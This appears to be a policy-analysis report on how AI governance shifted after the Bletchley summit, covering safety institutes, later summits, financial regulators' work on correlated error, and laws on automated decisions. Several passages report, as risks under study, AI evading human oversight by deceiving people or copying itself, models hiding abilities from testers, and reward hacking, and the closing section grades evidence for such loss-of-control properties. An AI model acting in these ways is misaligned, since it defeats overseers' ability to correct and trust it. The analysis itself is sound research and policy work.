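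In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A year later the centre still had no basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had advanced Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding.

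The mandate of South Korea's institute names loss of control, as Britain's first mandate did. Singapore's institute addresses both sides of the dispute. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a chapter on controlling highly capable systems and a slightly longer one on societal resilience, which covers monitoring how AI is used and responding to incidents. A companion report on AI agents includes principles for interrupting agents, human oversight and keeping groups of agents stable. These are proposals for research and good practice, so they are evidence of what the institute thinks is important but not of what it spends.

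The EU's AI Office is a different kind of body because it helps enforce a law. Its priorities follow the AI Act and the Code of Practice, so they include loss of control. Uuk and colleagues note that tests of whether a model can persuade people or copy itself are relevant to misuse as well as loss of control, so the same money can help address both, though it won't do much for the forty lenders.

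### Why did bias go?

The timing counts against the simplest version of the crowding-out claim. Ministers put bias in the remit in 2023, when warnings about rogue AI were most prominent, and removed it 15 months later in a letter mostly about weapons, hackers and criminals. The American change is also evidence against the claim, since Lutnick's instructions put security first too. Both institutes also dropped the word "safety" from their names.

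Kyle gave another reason in his letter, which was that the new focus matched what the public expected of such a body. He also wrote that Britain could not seize AI's opportunities without dealing with its risks. A government that wanted economic growth from AI had reason to prefer an institute that would reassure businesses about hackers over one that might criticize their hiring software. That motive is plausible, but the letter isn't enough to confirm it, because ministers choose which reasons to publish.

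Staff records would be more informative than the letter. Suppose the institute had ten people testing for bias in January 2025. If they spent the spring building tests for models that copy themselves, work on rogue models replaced work on bias. If they moved to the criminal misuse team, work on fraud and child abuse replaced it. The letter is consistent with both possibilities, and also with the institute having had hardly anyone testing for bias.

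A weaker version of the critics' claim is more plausible. The focus on frontier models, which predates the turn to security, made bias easy to drop once ministers wanted a sharper mission. The institute's research agenda favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and risks that the most advanced AI especially worsens. A cheap, biased hiring tool doesn't meet the last criterion and probably doesn't meet the others. Loss of control met the institute's criteria and stayed on the agenda.

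Loss of control has since become more prominent. On 30 November 2026 the government published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute thought, with great uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. Burnham had read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs that day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham made human control the core principle of Britain's plans for the G20 and gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards.

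The danger described in the letter comes partly from delegation. The institute worried about companies using AI to build their next models, perhaps eventually with no human involvement. Companies could reach that point one stage of research at a time, much as the two insurers gave up their claims assessors. Burnham's first guardrail was that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, which the housing office could no longer do. But he proposed it for frontier AI, and the announcement does not extend it to councils.

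The turn to security has created another risk to some of the institute's research on loss of control. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days, but a government that sees advanced models as strategic assets could cut it off again.

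Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access, for example by helping British firms that test AI and by developing ways to trace what AI agents do. Ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate for it to support those firms, because it is currently a security research body. They also advise it not to become a research funder, which would rule out a larger round of the grants that paid for most of its early work on systemic risk. Yet research on overreliance is less exposed to a dispute with Washington than tests of unreleased models are. For example, the institute would need a British council's cooperation to study what housing staff have forgotten, but it would not need an American company's permission.

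## Did later summits and scientific reports broaden the agenda?

Governments added jobs, energy and access to AI to the agenda at the three summits after Bletchley. Their promises became more specific in Seoul in 2024, then vaguer in Paris and New Delhi, and by 2026 their joint declaration did not mention loss of control. The scientific reports that resulted from Bletchley instead narrowed their scope in 2026, after a broad edition in 2025. Both editions treated accumulated delegation as a minor subject.

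### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They also agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the more detailed *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign this statement. The ministers identified two severe risks from frontier models. A model might help people outside governments obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work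 out thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

This was a much clearer description of active loss of control than Bletchley's. But the ministers came close to recommending the passive kind. They welcomed AI in welfare administration and "automated procedures" in public services, so a council that let software manage its housing list would have been following their advice. Their principles included meaningful human oversight, but not keeping staff who could still do the work by hand.

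France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) applies only to civil uses of AI and aims to avoid market concentration, improve the future of work and make AI environmentally sustainable. It acknowledges the safety commitments made at the earlier summits, but sets no thresholds and mentions neither biological weapons nor models that evade oversight.

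Although participants came from more than 100 countries, only 58 signed the statement, along with the EU and the African Union. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Their reasons differed. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Three days after the summit ended, Britain renamed its safety institute.

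Both countries, along with China and Russia, endorsed the declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted in New Delhi a year later. The first list of endorsers had 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The declaration has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and affordable access to AI. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk" or "safety".

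| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU, without China | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, without the US and UK | 87 countries and two organisations at first |
| Active loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Evasion of human oversight | Absent | Absent |
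| Accumulated delegation | Absent | Only a general principle of human oversight | Absent | Absent |
| Work | Employment as an area where AI already posed risks | Retraining | A network of observatories to study AI at work | Voluntary principles on retraining |
| Energy and environment | Sustainability in passing | Environmental footprint of AI | An observatory on AI's energy use | Voluntary principles on efficient AI |
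| Market power | Absent | Access to AI resources for small firms | Avoiding market concentration | Affordable access to AI resources |

### Did the wider agenda replace the promises?

More governments joined the later summits, and they took up employment, inequality, energy and market power, several of which Bletchley's organisers had left to other bodies. This can be read as the maturing of a process that began with fear of catastrophe. The longer list of subjects could also have disguised a retreat, in which safety of every kind gave way to investment and national competition.

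One way to compare these commitments is by whether a government could break them. The ministers in Seoul set themselves a target of having proposals on thresholds by February 2025, so anyone could see if they missed it. The Paris promises can be partly checked too, for example by seeing whether the observatory on AI at work exists. But the governments in New Delhi mostly took "note" of voluntary charters, networks and guides that others could use, and it is hard to see how a signatory could fail to do that.

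So Paris gives the first reading some support, at least on work and energy, while New Delhi fits the second better. The New Delhi declaration covers retraining, but it doesn't describe job losses as a risk or give any government a duty to workers who lose their jobs. Its signatories want to make AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain, which could weaken the largest firms but could equally bring them millions of new customers.

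The investment announced at the two summits fits the same pattern. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to promote €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. A year later, Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, mentioned a "$200 billion boost" in the headline alongside the declaration. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) approvingly describes New Delhi as a "decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

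Two facts weaken the second reading. Bletchley's declaration wasn't binding either, so governments had few firm commitments to abandon. Some of the safety work also continued without them. Companies had made their own safety commitments at Seoul, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing frontier risks in 2025.

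Access to AI was also a serious issue in its own right for many of the countries at the New Delhi summit. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A health minister whose hospitals can't afford any AI has good reason to spend the summit on access rather than on doctors' overreliance on AI.

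People on both sides of the original dispute attacked the Paris summit. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a missed opportunity. He wanted governments to pay more attention to misuse and the dangers of autonomous systems, but also to economic disruption, a diffuse harm. Hiatus, a French coalition that included the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, formed shortly before the summit to resist the mass rollout of AI, citing damage to rights, work and the environment. A promise to study AI's energy use was unlikely to win over groups that objected to the new data centres themselves.

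New Delhi was worse by the standards of both Amodei and the civil society participants at Bletchley. Amodei had asked for three subjects to top the next summit's agenda, but the New Delhi declaration covers misuse only through general remarks on security, leaves out autonomous systems, and reduces economic disruption to a question of skills. The civil society participants had called for mandatory testing and transparency, but governments there recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". If concern about rogue models had kept everyday harms off the agenda, its disappearance should have left room for firmer promises on those harms, but none followed.

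The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists its two priorities as prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Nearly any harm would fit under the second, and the organisers have deliberately left room for new developments. They also plan preparatory events that civil society can join.

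Switzerland has hinted at what it wants to discuss at the 2027 summit in Geneva. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, spoke for about 40 countries at a UN meeting in July 2026. He said governments should recognise the threats of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, and added that Switzerland would emphasise the participation of developing countries at the summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) promises that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda. This partly addresses the old complaint about company influence, although companies can still attend. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

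### How the scientific reports divided up delegation

The scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley was better placed than any declaration to keep attention on accumulated delegation to AI. Its first full edition, in January 2025, briefly described passive loss of control as one of two kinds. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept the label but moved most of the subject out of the chapter on loss of control.

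The report describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The housing office could meet the cost criterion, since it would have to recruit and train a new team. But a footnote limits the chapter to active loss of control and refers readers to a section on human autonomy, where similar passive scenarios are "partly discussed".

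That section has useful evidence about individuals. In one study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after they began using it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The clinicians resemble the housing staff who forget how to rank applicants, and the participants resemble the clerk who stops checking.

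The section hardly covers institutions such as the council. Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as a person's capacity for self-rule, and mention institutions mainly in a paragraph on gaps in the evidence. There they suggest that people with weaker skills could become unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that many individual losses could add up to wider social damage, but they call these possibilities "highly speculative". As a result, neither the chapter about what AI systems do nor the section about what happens to individual people fully covers an institution that can't function without its software.

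Another part of the process appears in the report's section on labour markets. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect of AI on overall employment. But in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment fell among younger workers while it held steady or rose among older ones. British firms with high exposure to AI also slowed their hiring, especially of juniors. The report treats this as a problem for young people looking for work. In ten years, it could also leave firms in the same position as the two insurers, with too few experienced staff to take a task back from AI.

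The chapter on loss of control also discusses delegation, though less directly. One of the three conditions for active loss of control is that people give a system enough access and permissions to do harm, and Bengio and colleagues note that competition may push people to spend less on safeguards. This account treats delegation as a way for a misaligned system to cause harm, and leaves out the case where the system behaves but people can't manage without it.

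The most practical idea for the housing office is a "reliance drill", a regular test of whether staff depend too much on AI. A council could have its clerks rank twenty applicants by hand every three months and compare the results with the software's. The drill takes little effort in the first year, when everyone remembers how to rank applicants by hand. Managers would probably be tempted to cancel it later because the results would keep showing no problem.

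The writers' expertise suggests that they limited the scope deliberately rather than overlooking these subjects. They included Kasirzadeh, who developed the accumulative hypothesis; Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the paper on gradual disempowerment; Davidson, who criticised that paper; and Rishi Bommasani, who had studied how shared models fail the same people. Bengio explains in a foreword that the team consulted widely, then narrowed the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier so that it would complement other work, including that of a UN scientific panel. Bletchley's organisers had justified their agenda in almost the same way.

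The page counts favour loss of control less than the critics might expect. Loss of control has eight pages, while human autonomy has seven and labour markets five, so these two systemic risks together have more space. Deliberate misuse has 26 pages, more than all three combined.

### Single points of failure

Market concentration lost the most. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024, nine months before the Paris summit, devoted a section to it, warning that bugs or biases in a dominant model could affect many organisations and that an attack on one widely used AI service could disrupt critical infrastructure. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also had a section on the subject and found little research on how to predict or prevent such failures.

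The 2026 edition has no section on concentration of power, although Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister whose country was about to host the summit, wrote in a foreword that the report covers it. The chapter on reliability mentions that AI agents might fail together, but notes that evidence is limited.

The problem persisted. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 just three companies held 88% of the market for language models that businesses pay to build on. They argue that this concentration is part of loss of control, because societies recover from shocks more easily when their institutions fail for unrelated reasons. Their example is Amazon, whose online shop had a series of failures in March 2026 after the company required most of its engineers to use its own AI coding agent and cut many office jobs. Internal documents linked the failures to changes made with AI, but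 Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault, so the case is only suggestive. It also involves one company's dependence on one tool, while the larger worry is a flaw that reaches thousands of companies through the same supplier.

Bengio and colleagues could defend the omission by arguing that concentration is a feature of markets, not a new ability of frontier models. But they also say they focus on areas where scientific understanding is most limited. The previous edition had found little research on single points of failure, so by that standard there was a strong case for keeping the topic.

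### Resilience in the Singapore Consensus

A few months later, in July 2026, some of the same scientists put more emphasis on society. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made societal resilience a fourth main area of research, alongside assessing risks, building reliable systems and controlling them after release. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They made resilience a main area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that trying to prevent harm was not enough.

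Resilience here mostly means preparing for attacks and accidents. The priorities in the summary include repairing weaknesses in critical infrastructure faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, reporting serious incidents and tracing what AI agents do. These measures would help a society cope with a cyberattack, including the one that causes the final collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario. They would do less about the years of gradual weakening beforehand, and they would not train people to rank housing applicants.

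The Consensus comes closest to addressing accumulated delegation when it discusses AI companies. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, and the contributors warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the combined system. Suppose a company has one model write code, a second review it and a third check the reviews. Even if all three worked as intended, the company could eventually have no staff who could tell. The contributors list this problem alongside models that hide their abilities from testers. Here, research on rogue models has led people to identify a form of passive loss of control, though only inside the companies that build the models.

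The Consensus isn't independent evidence of a shift in scientific opinion, because its contributors designed it to complement the *International AI Safety Report* and Bengio helped to lead both.

### Would the agenda have widened without Bletchley?

The Paris summit had a wider agenda than Bletchley, but the order of events doesn't show that Bletchley caused the change. In the 15 months between them, the summit changed hosts, the United States changed presidents, and many more people started using AI at work. France and India also had their own reasons to discuss investment and access. Any of these could have put jobs and energy on the agenda.

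The United Nations' work on AI began separately from the summits and offers a rough comparison. Its advisory body on AI started work in October 2023, shortly before Bletchley, and the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI for sustainable development in March 2024. The leaders in Seoul cited both. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with participants from more than 170 countries. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) described the dialogue's central question as whether AI can benefit everyone safely, fairly and without catastrophic harm. That agenda was at least as broad as the summits', which suggests that Bletchley wasn't necessary for a broad agenda, although by then UN diplomats had seen four summits and could have borrowed from them.

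Some signatories do describe a continuous process. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* presents the Paris statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. But governments routinely credit earlier meetings, whether or not those meetings changed their minds. Drafts of the Paris statement, or interviews with the French officials who wrote it, would be much better evidence of whether the earlier summits shaped it.

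The scientific review has the clearest link to Bletchley, because governments there agreed to create it. Within seven months it had produced a chapter on market concentration, a subject that the Bletchley Declaration had left out. A summit about extreme risks had therefore led to work on a structural harm. But when Bengio and colleagues explained in 2026 why they had narrowed their scope, they quoted the Declaration's emphasis on risks at the frontier.

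## Did other regulators take up the harms that Bletchley left out?

Other regulators took up some of the harms that the Bletchley organisers left to them. Financial authorities have examined correlated error in detail but still can't measure it directly. Their main reports have led to monitoring and guidance, but no binding rule aimed at it. Legislators wrote rules on automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, then postponed or cut back the most ambitious ones. They moved much faster on companion chatbots. No authority has taken charge of accumulated delegation across a whole economy.

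### Finance worried about shared models before Bletchley

Correlated error was a familiar idea in finance, where many banks had misjudged the same mortgage risks before the 2008 crisis. Gensler and Bailey (2020) applied it to AI in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, three years before the summit. They warned that broad adoption of deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI, could gradually make the financial system more uniform and interconnected. Finance had not yet adopted deep learning that broadly, so their warning was a forecast with no record of failures to draw on.

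Gary Gensler gained some power to act on the warning when he became chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021. But the AI rules he proposed in 2023 dealt with conflicts of interest, according to Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance*. For example, a trading app's software might nudge customers towards trades that earn the app more money. So even a regulator who had written a paper about AI and financial crises began with a harm that obviously benefits someone. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, after Gensler had left.

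The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities but can't bind them. In November 2024 it listed market correlations among the weaknesses that AI could amplify, alongside dependence on outside suppliers, cyber risk and problems with the models (FSB, 2024). It concluded that existing rules addressed many of these weaknesses but might not be comprehensive. It also had little data on how much firms were using AI.

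A year later, the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) examined what its members were able to monitor, drawing on 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on whether firms used AI, but few collected any on whether AI was making firms behave alike. Fewer than half gathered monitoring data every year, and none did so more often.

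The report found that direct indicators of AI-driven correlation, such as a measure of how models interact, did not exist. It suggested proxies, such as the number of institutions using each popular pre-trained model. That count is hard to make because firms classify their models inconsistently. Some firms that buy and modify a model call it third-party, while others call it their own. If forty lenders each adjusted the same vendor's credit-scoring model, a survey could record forty internal models and no common supplier.

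Researchers can also study what happens when an AI tool suddenly becomes unavailable. The FSB cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. That is decent evidence that investors use ChatGPT when they trade, but weaker evidence that it leads them to make the same mistakes. The FSB found little empirical evidence so far that AI-driven correlation affects markets. The risk may be small, or hardly anyone may have been able to look for it. The FSB had already said in 2017 that such risks were difficult to monitor.

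### The Bank of England describes the problem

The Bank of England has come closest to describing the forty lenders. Its Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, including those that arise even when every firm manages its own risks well. In the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the committee considered what would happen if many firms relied on the same open-source components or data. An unnoticed error or bias could cause them all to misjudge the same risks and lend to the wrong people. The committee compared this with the collective mispricing of risk before 2008, and added that some households and businesses could lose access to services.

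The committee also gave reasons why AI might make markets safer. Better use of data could help funds avoid having to sell everything at once in a crisis. Investment managers might use AI to tailor portfolios to each client, which would make investors less alike. The committee had little of the data needed to settle which effect is larger. Firms use AI inside many internal processes, so its effects may not show up in the market figures and measures of resilience that the committee normally watches. In a 2024 survey, about half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

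The committee decided to monitor the risks before considering new rules. It listed sources of information it might add, such as reports of AI incidents, closer supervision of AI models used in lending, and exercises that simulate the whole system. It also accepted that rules that keep each firm safe may not be enough to protect the system.

Britain already had one binding regime that might help. A 2023 law lets regulators set requirements for "critical third parties", outside suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. The regulators published their rules in November 2024, but these apply only to companies that the Treasury designates. MPs on the Treasury Committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In April 2026, the Treasury was still gathering evidence, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses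 to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

Designating a supplier would help most with outages. If its servers failed and thousands of payments stopped, everyone would know within minutes. A lending model that refuses good borrowers causes no outage, so nobody would have a reason to invoke the regime.

### Attention turns to agents

The same MPs accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was already running simulations, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told the committee that testing would focus on herding, in which AI agents all sell at once and worsen a fall in prices.

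Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes one such project, Project Logos, in which the Bank and an arm of the Bank for International Settlements put AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The simulation could supply some of the direct evidence that the FSB found missing in 2025, but it can't establish how many real funds will use such agents or how similar those agents will be.

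Real funds and banks were still cautious in adopting advanced AI. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) concluded that firms had not yet adopted it in a way that created systemic risk, though that could change rapidly. The committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

The best figures came in October from a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to be using agents within a year for any sensitive task such as making trades or starting payments.

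Another survey, published by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance in June, gives a very different impression. According to CIO Dive, it found that 93% of the financial firms with agents gave them autonomy. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The Bank and the FCA distinguish agents that act within fixed rules, agents that need approval for some actions, and agents that act with little human involvement. A broader definition would include all three as autonomous.

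By November, the Bank of England was discussing both sides of the Bletchley dispute together. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that shared technologies and suppliers are deepening the connections between firms, and in the same passage cites recent incidents that illustrated how hard it is to control AI agents, singly or in groups. Business Quarter reports the committee's view that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent did what its owner intended. For example, if thousands of savers each asked an agent to find the best interest rate, the agents might all move money out of the same bank within an hour.

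Cyberattacks still seemed more urgent. In June Breeden called the threat to cyber resilience her "most proximate" concern about AI and financial stability, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks*. Firms in the October survey also ranked cyber risk as the most significant systemic concern.

New guidance in 2026 mostly addressed firms individually, which does little about errors they share. In June, the FSB consulted on 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI. RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* groups them into governance, managing risks as a firm develops and uses AI, and cyber and supplier risks. The FCA, concerned about the spread of agents in consumer banking, went further in July and called for tougher AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026).

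### Laws on automated decisions

The EU's AI Act deals with everyday harms mainly through its high-risk rules, which are separate from its rules for frontier models. They apply to AI of any size used for purposes such as choosing job applicants, assessing whether people can repay loans and deciding who receives public assistance, so they would cover the forty lenders and probably the housing office. Suppliers must manage risks and design systems that people can oversee. The Act also requires that these overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system.

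This comes much closer to addressing the housing office's problem than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. But it requires suppliers to assess their own systems, and forty lenders could each use a compliant system and still make the same error. Even an overseer who knows about automation bias may be the only person left in the office to check the system's decisions.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendments of July 2026 moved the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards on how to comply were late and some countries had not appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. It also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to reduce costs for European businesses.

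Colorado passed the first broad American state law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. It required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, including decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said that it might hold back innovation and that a national approach would be better than a patchwork of state laws. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect with a narrower law that starts in January 2027.

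Bletchley's organisers had expected the Council of Europe, among other bodies, to handle wider harms. In September 2024, it opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature. The treaty legally binds countries that ratify it, but its firmest duties concern public authorities and companies acting for them. Governments have more choice about how to address AI in other private companies. A country that ratified the treaty could therefore have a clear duty concerning the local council's housing software, but much more freedom over the forty lenders.

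Laws on companion chatbots came faster. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a way of responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and include rules on telling users that the companion isn't human. California's also lets people sue if a violation injures them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on chatbots for children, arguing that it could end up banning minors from using them.

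These laws address one form of overreliance, in which someone such as a lonely teenager comes to depend on a chatbot. That dependence affects an identifiable person, and parents can point to the product and the company that sold it. It is harder to identify a victim, a product or a company responsible when a whole insurance industry relies on AI and stops training claims assessors.

### Who is watching the assessors disappear?

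No single authority is responsible for noticing that an economy is losing its ability to work without AI. Financial regulators watch finance, and the AI Security Institute can study critical overreliance but can't order an insurer or a council to address it. Each regulator might reasonably decide that AI use in its own sector is harmless. None of them would oversee the insurers' shared supply of trained assessors, because it belongs to no firm and nobody licenses it.

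Governments do measure how many businesses use AI. The FSB describes a US Census Bureau survey, published every two weeks, in which firms report whether they use AI to produce goods or services and whether they plan to within six months. An insurer that uses AI and still employs forty assessors would give the same answer as one that uses AI and has no assessors left.

The Bank of England and the FCA come closer, because their survey measures how much authority firms give their agents. But it doesn't measure how hard that authority would be to take back. Suppose an insurer's staff approve every payment that an agent recommends. In the survey's terms, the agent only supports decisions, but staff who have never assessed a claim themselves may have no idea when to refuse.

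British financial regulators could adapt their existing rules. Firms must set limits on how much disruption to their important services they could tolerate, and be able to keep those services running in a severe but plausible disruption. A supervisor could ask an insurer how it would settle claims if its AI system were unavailable for three months. The answer would show more about how much work the insurer has handed over to AI than any count of agents would.

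The insurer could pass such a test by arranging for a second AI supplier to take over, which would protect it from an outage but still leave it unable to judge claims itself. If both suppliers' models underpaid the same kind of claim, the backup would repeat the error. Supervisors would have to ask specifically whether people could do the work, which makes sense only for tasks where human judgement is worth the cost of keeping it.

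### Crowding out, lobbying, competition or difficulty?

Fear of rogue models is a poor explanation for the gaps in finance. The FSB and the Bank of England published their detailed work on shared models after Bletchley, when such fears should have drawn attention away from it. The FSB's 2025 report also covered misaligned AI and found that good indicators for it were just as hard to identify. If anything has recently distracted the Bank from lending models, it is more likely to be cyberattacks than rogue models.

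California provides further evidence against crowding out. The same legislature passed both SB 53 and the companion chatbot law, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53.

The critics have a better case in Europe. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk, began to apply on schedule in August 2025, while the rules on hiring and lending were delayed by 16 months. That difference is consistent with crowding out, but the general-purpose model companies could follow a code that experts had drafted in less than a year, while the hiring and lending rules depended on technical standards for many industries. Officials in Brussels and Colorado did not cite rogue AI as a reason for the delays.

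The timing is consistent with industry lobbying having influenced the Commission. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked it for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. That week a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. Lobbying may have persuaded the Commission, or the Commission may have hoped until the autumn that the standards would be ready. Business groups also campaigned against Colorado's original law, and legislators narrowed it.

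Competition between governments is the explanation that officials' own statements support most clearly. Polis worried about a state law's effect on innovation, and the Commission wanted to help European firms compete. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws singled out Colorado's as an example of harmful regulation. However, officials have an incentive to give this reason, since it sounds better than admitting that companies persuaded them. Competition is also hard to separate from lobbying, because companies usually lobby by warning that investment will go elsewhere.

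There is little British evidence of such pressure. In January 2026 three ministers wrote to financial regulators about AI-driven innovation (Breeden and Woods, 2026, *The Bank Of England And The UK Prudential Regulation Authority’s Response*). The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* also promotes wider use of AI by banks and insurers. Ministers clearly want more AI in finance, but regulators could encourage that and still count how many lenders use the same model.

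For correlated error, the best explanation is that harm without a culprit is hard to regulate. Financial authorities had the expertise and a mandate to protect the whole system, and they had recognised the problem years before Bletchley, but they still lacked a direct way to measure it. The speed of the chatbot laws is consistent with this, because legislators knew whom to protect and whom to regulate. Difficulty explains much less about the delays to Colorado's first law and the EU's high-risk rules, since legislators had already written both.

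It doesn't excuse the whole gap in finance either. Regulators could ask every lender which underlying model it uses, and whether it has modified it, by adding one or two questions to an existing survey. The authorities the FSB interviewed preferred rules that treat all technologies alike, and planned to rely on existing rules unless AI-specific ones became necessary. This saves them from rewriting their rules for each new tool, but they would have to ask lenders about their models to know whether AI-specific rules had become necessary.

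## Must governments choose between rogue-model risk and diffuse harm?

Governments mostly do not have to choose between rogue-model risk and diffuse harm. Incident reporting, outside audits and staff who can still do the work without AI help against both, if officials design them with both in mind. But testing models before release mostly protects against rogue models, and variety among models mostly protects against correlated error, so those two compete for money and staff. The evidence for active loss of control, especially since the incidents of 2026, is good enough to justify serious work on it but not to justify putting diffuse harm second.

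### How good is the evidence for active loss of control?

Uuk and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2025 and chose 19, favouring influential ones. They assessed how well each study supported the claim that AI has one or more of eight properties that appear in scenarios of active loss of control.

Three of the researchers independently graded each study on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote. Construct validity means that a test measures the property itself and not something that resembles it. Content validity means that it covers the whole property, and external validity means that the result would hold outside the experiment. A single "insufficient" grade made a study's evidence "speculative". If most grades were cautious, the property was rated weakly plausible, or weakly implausible if the study had found against it.

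| Property | Studies | Verdict | With strict grading | With generous grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
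| Persuasion (changing people's minds) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores it) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
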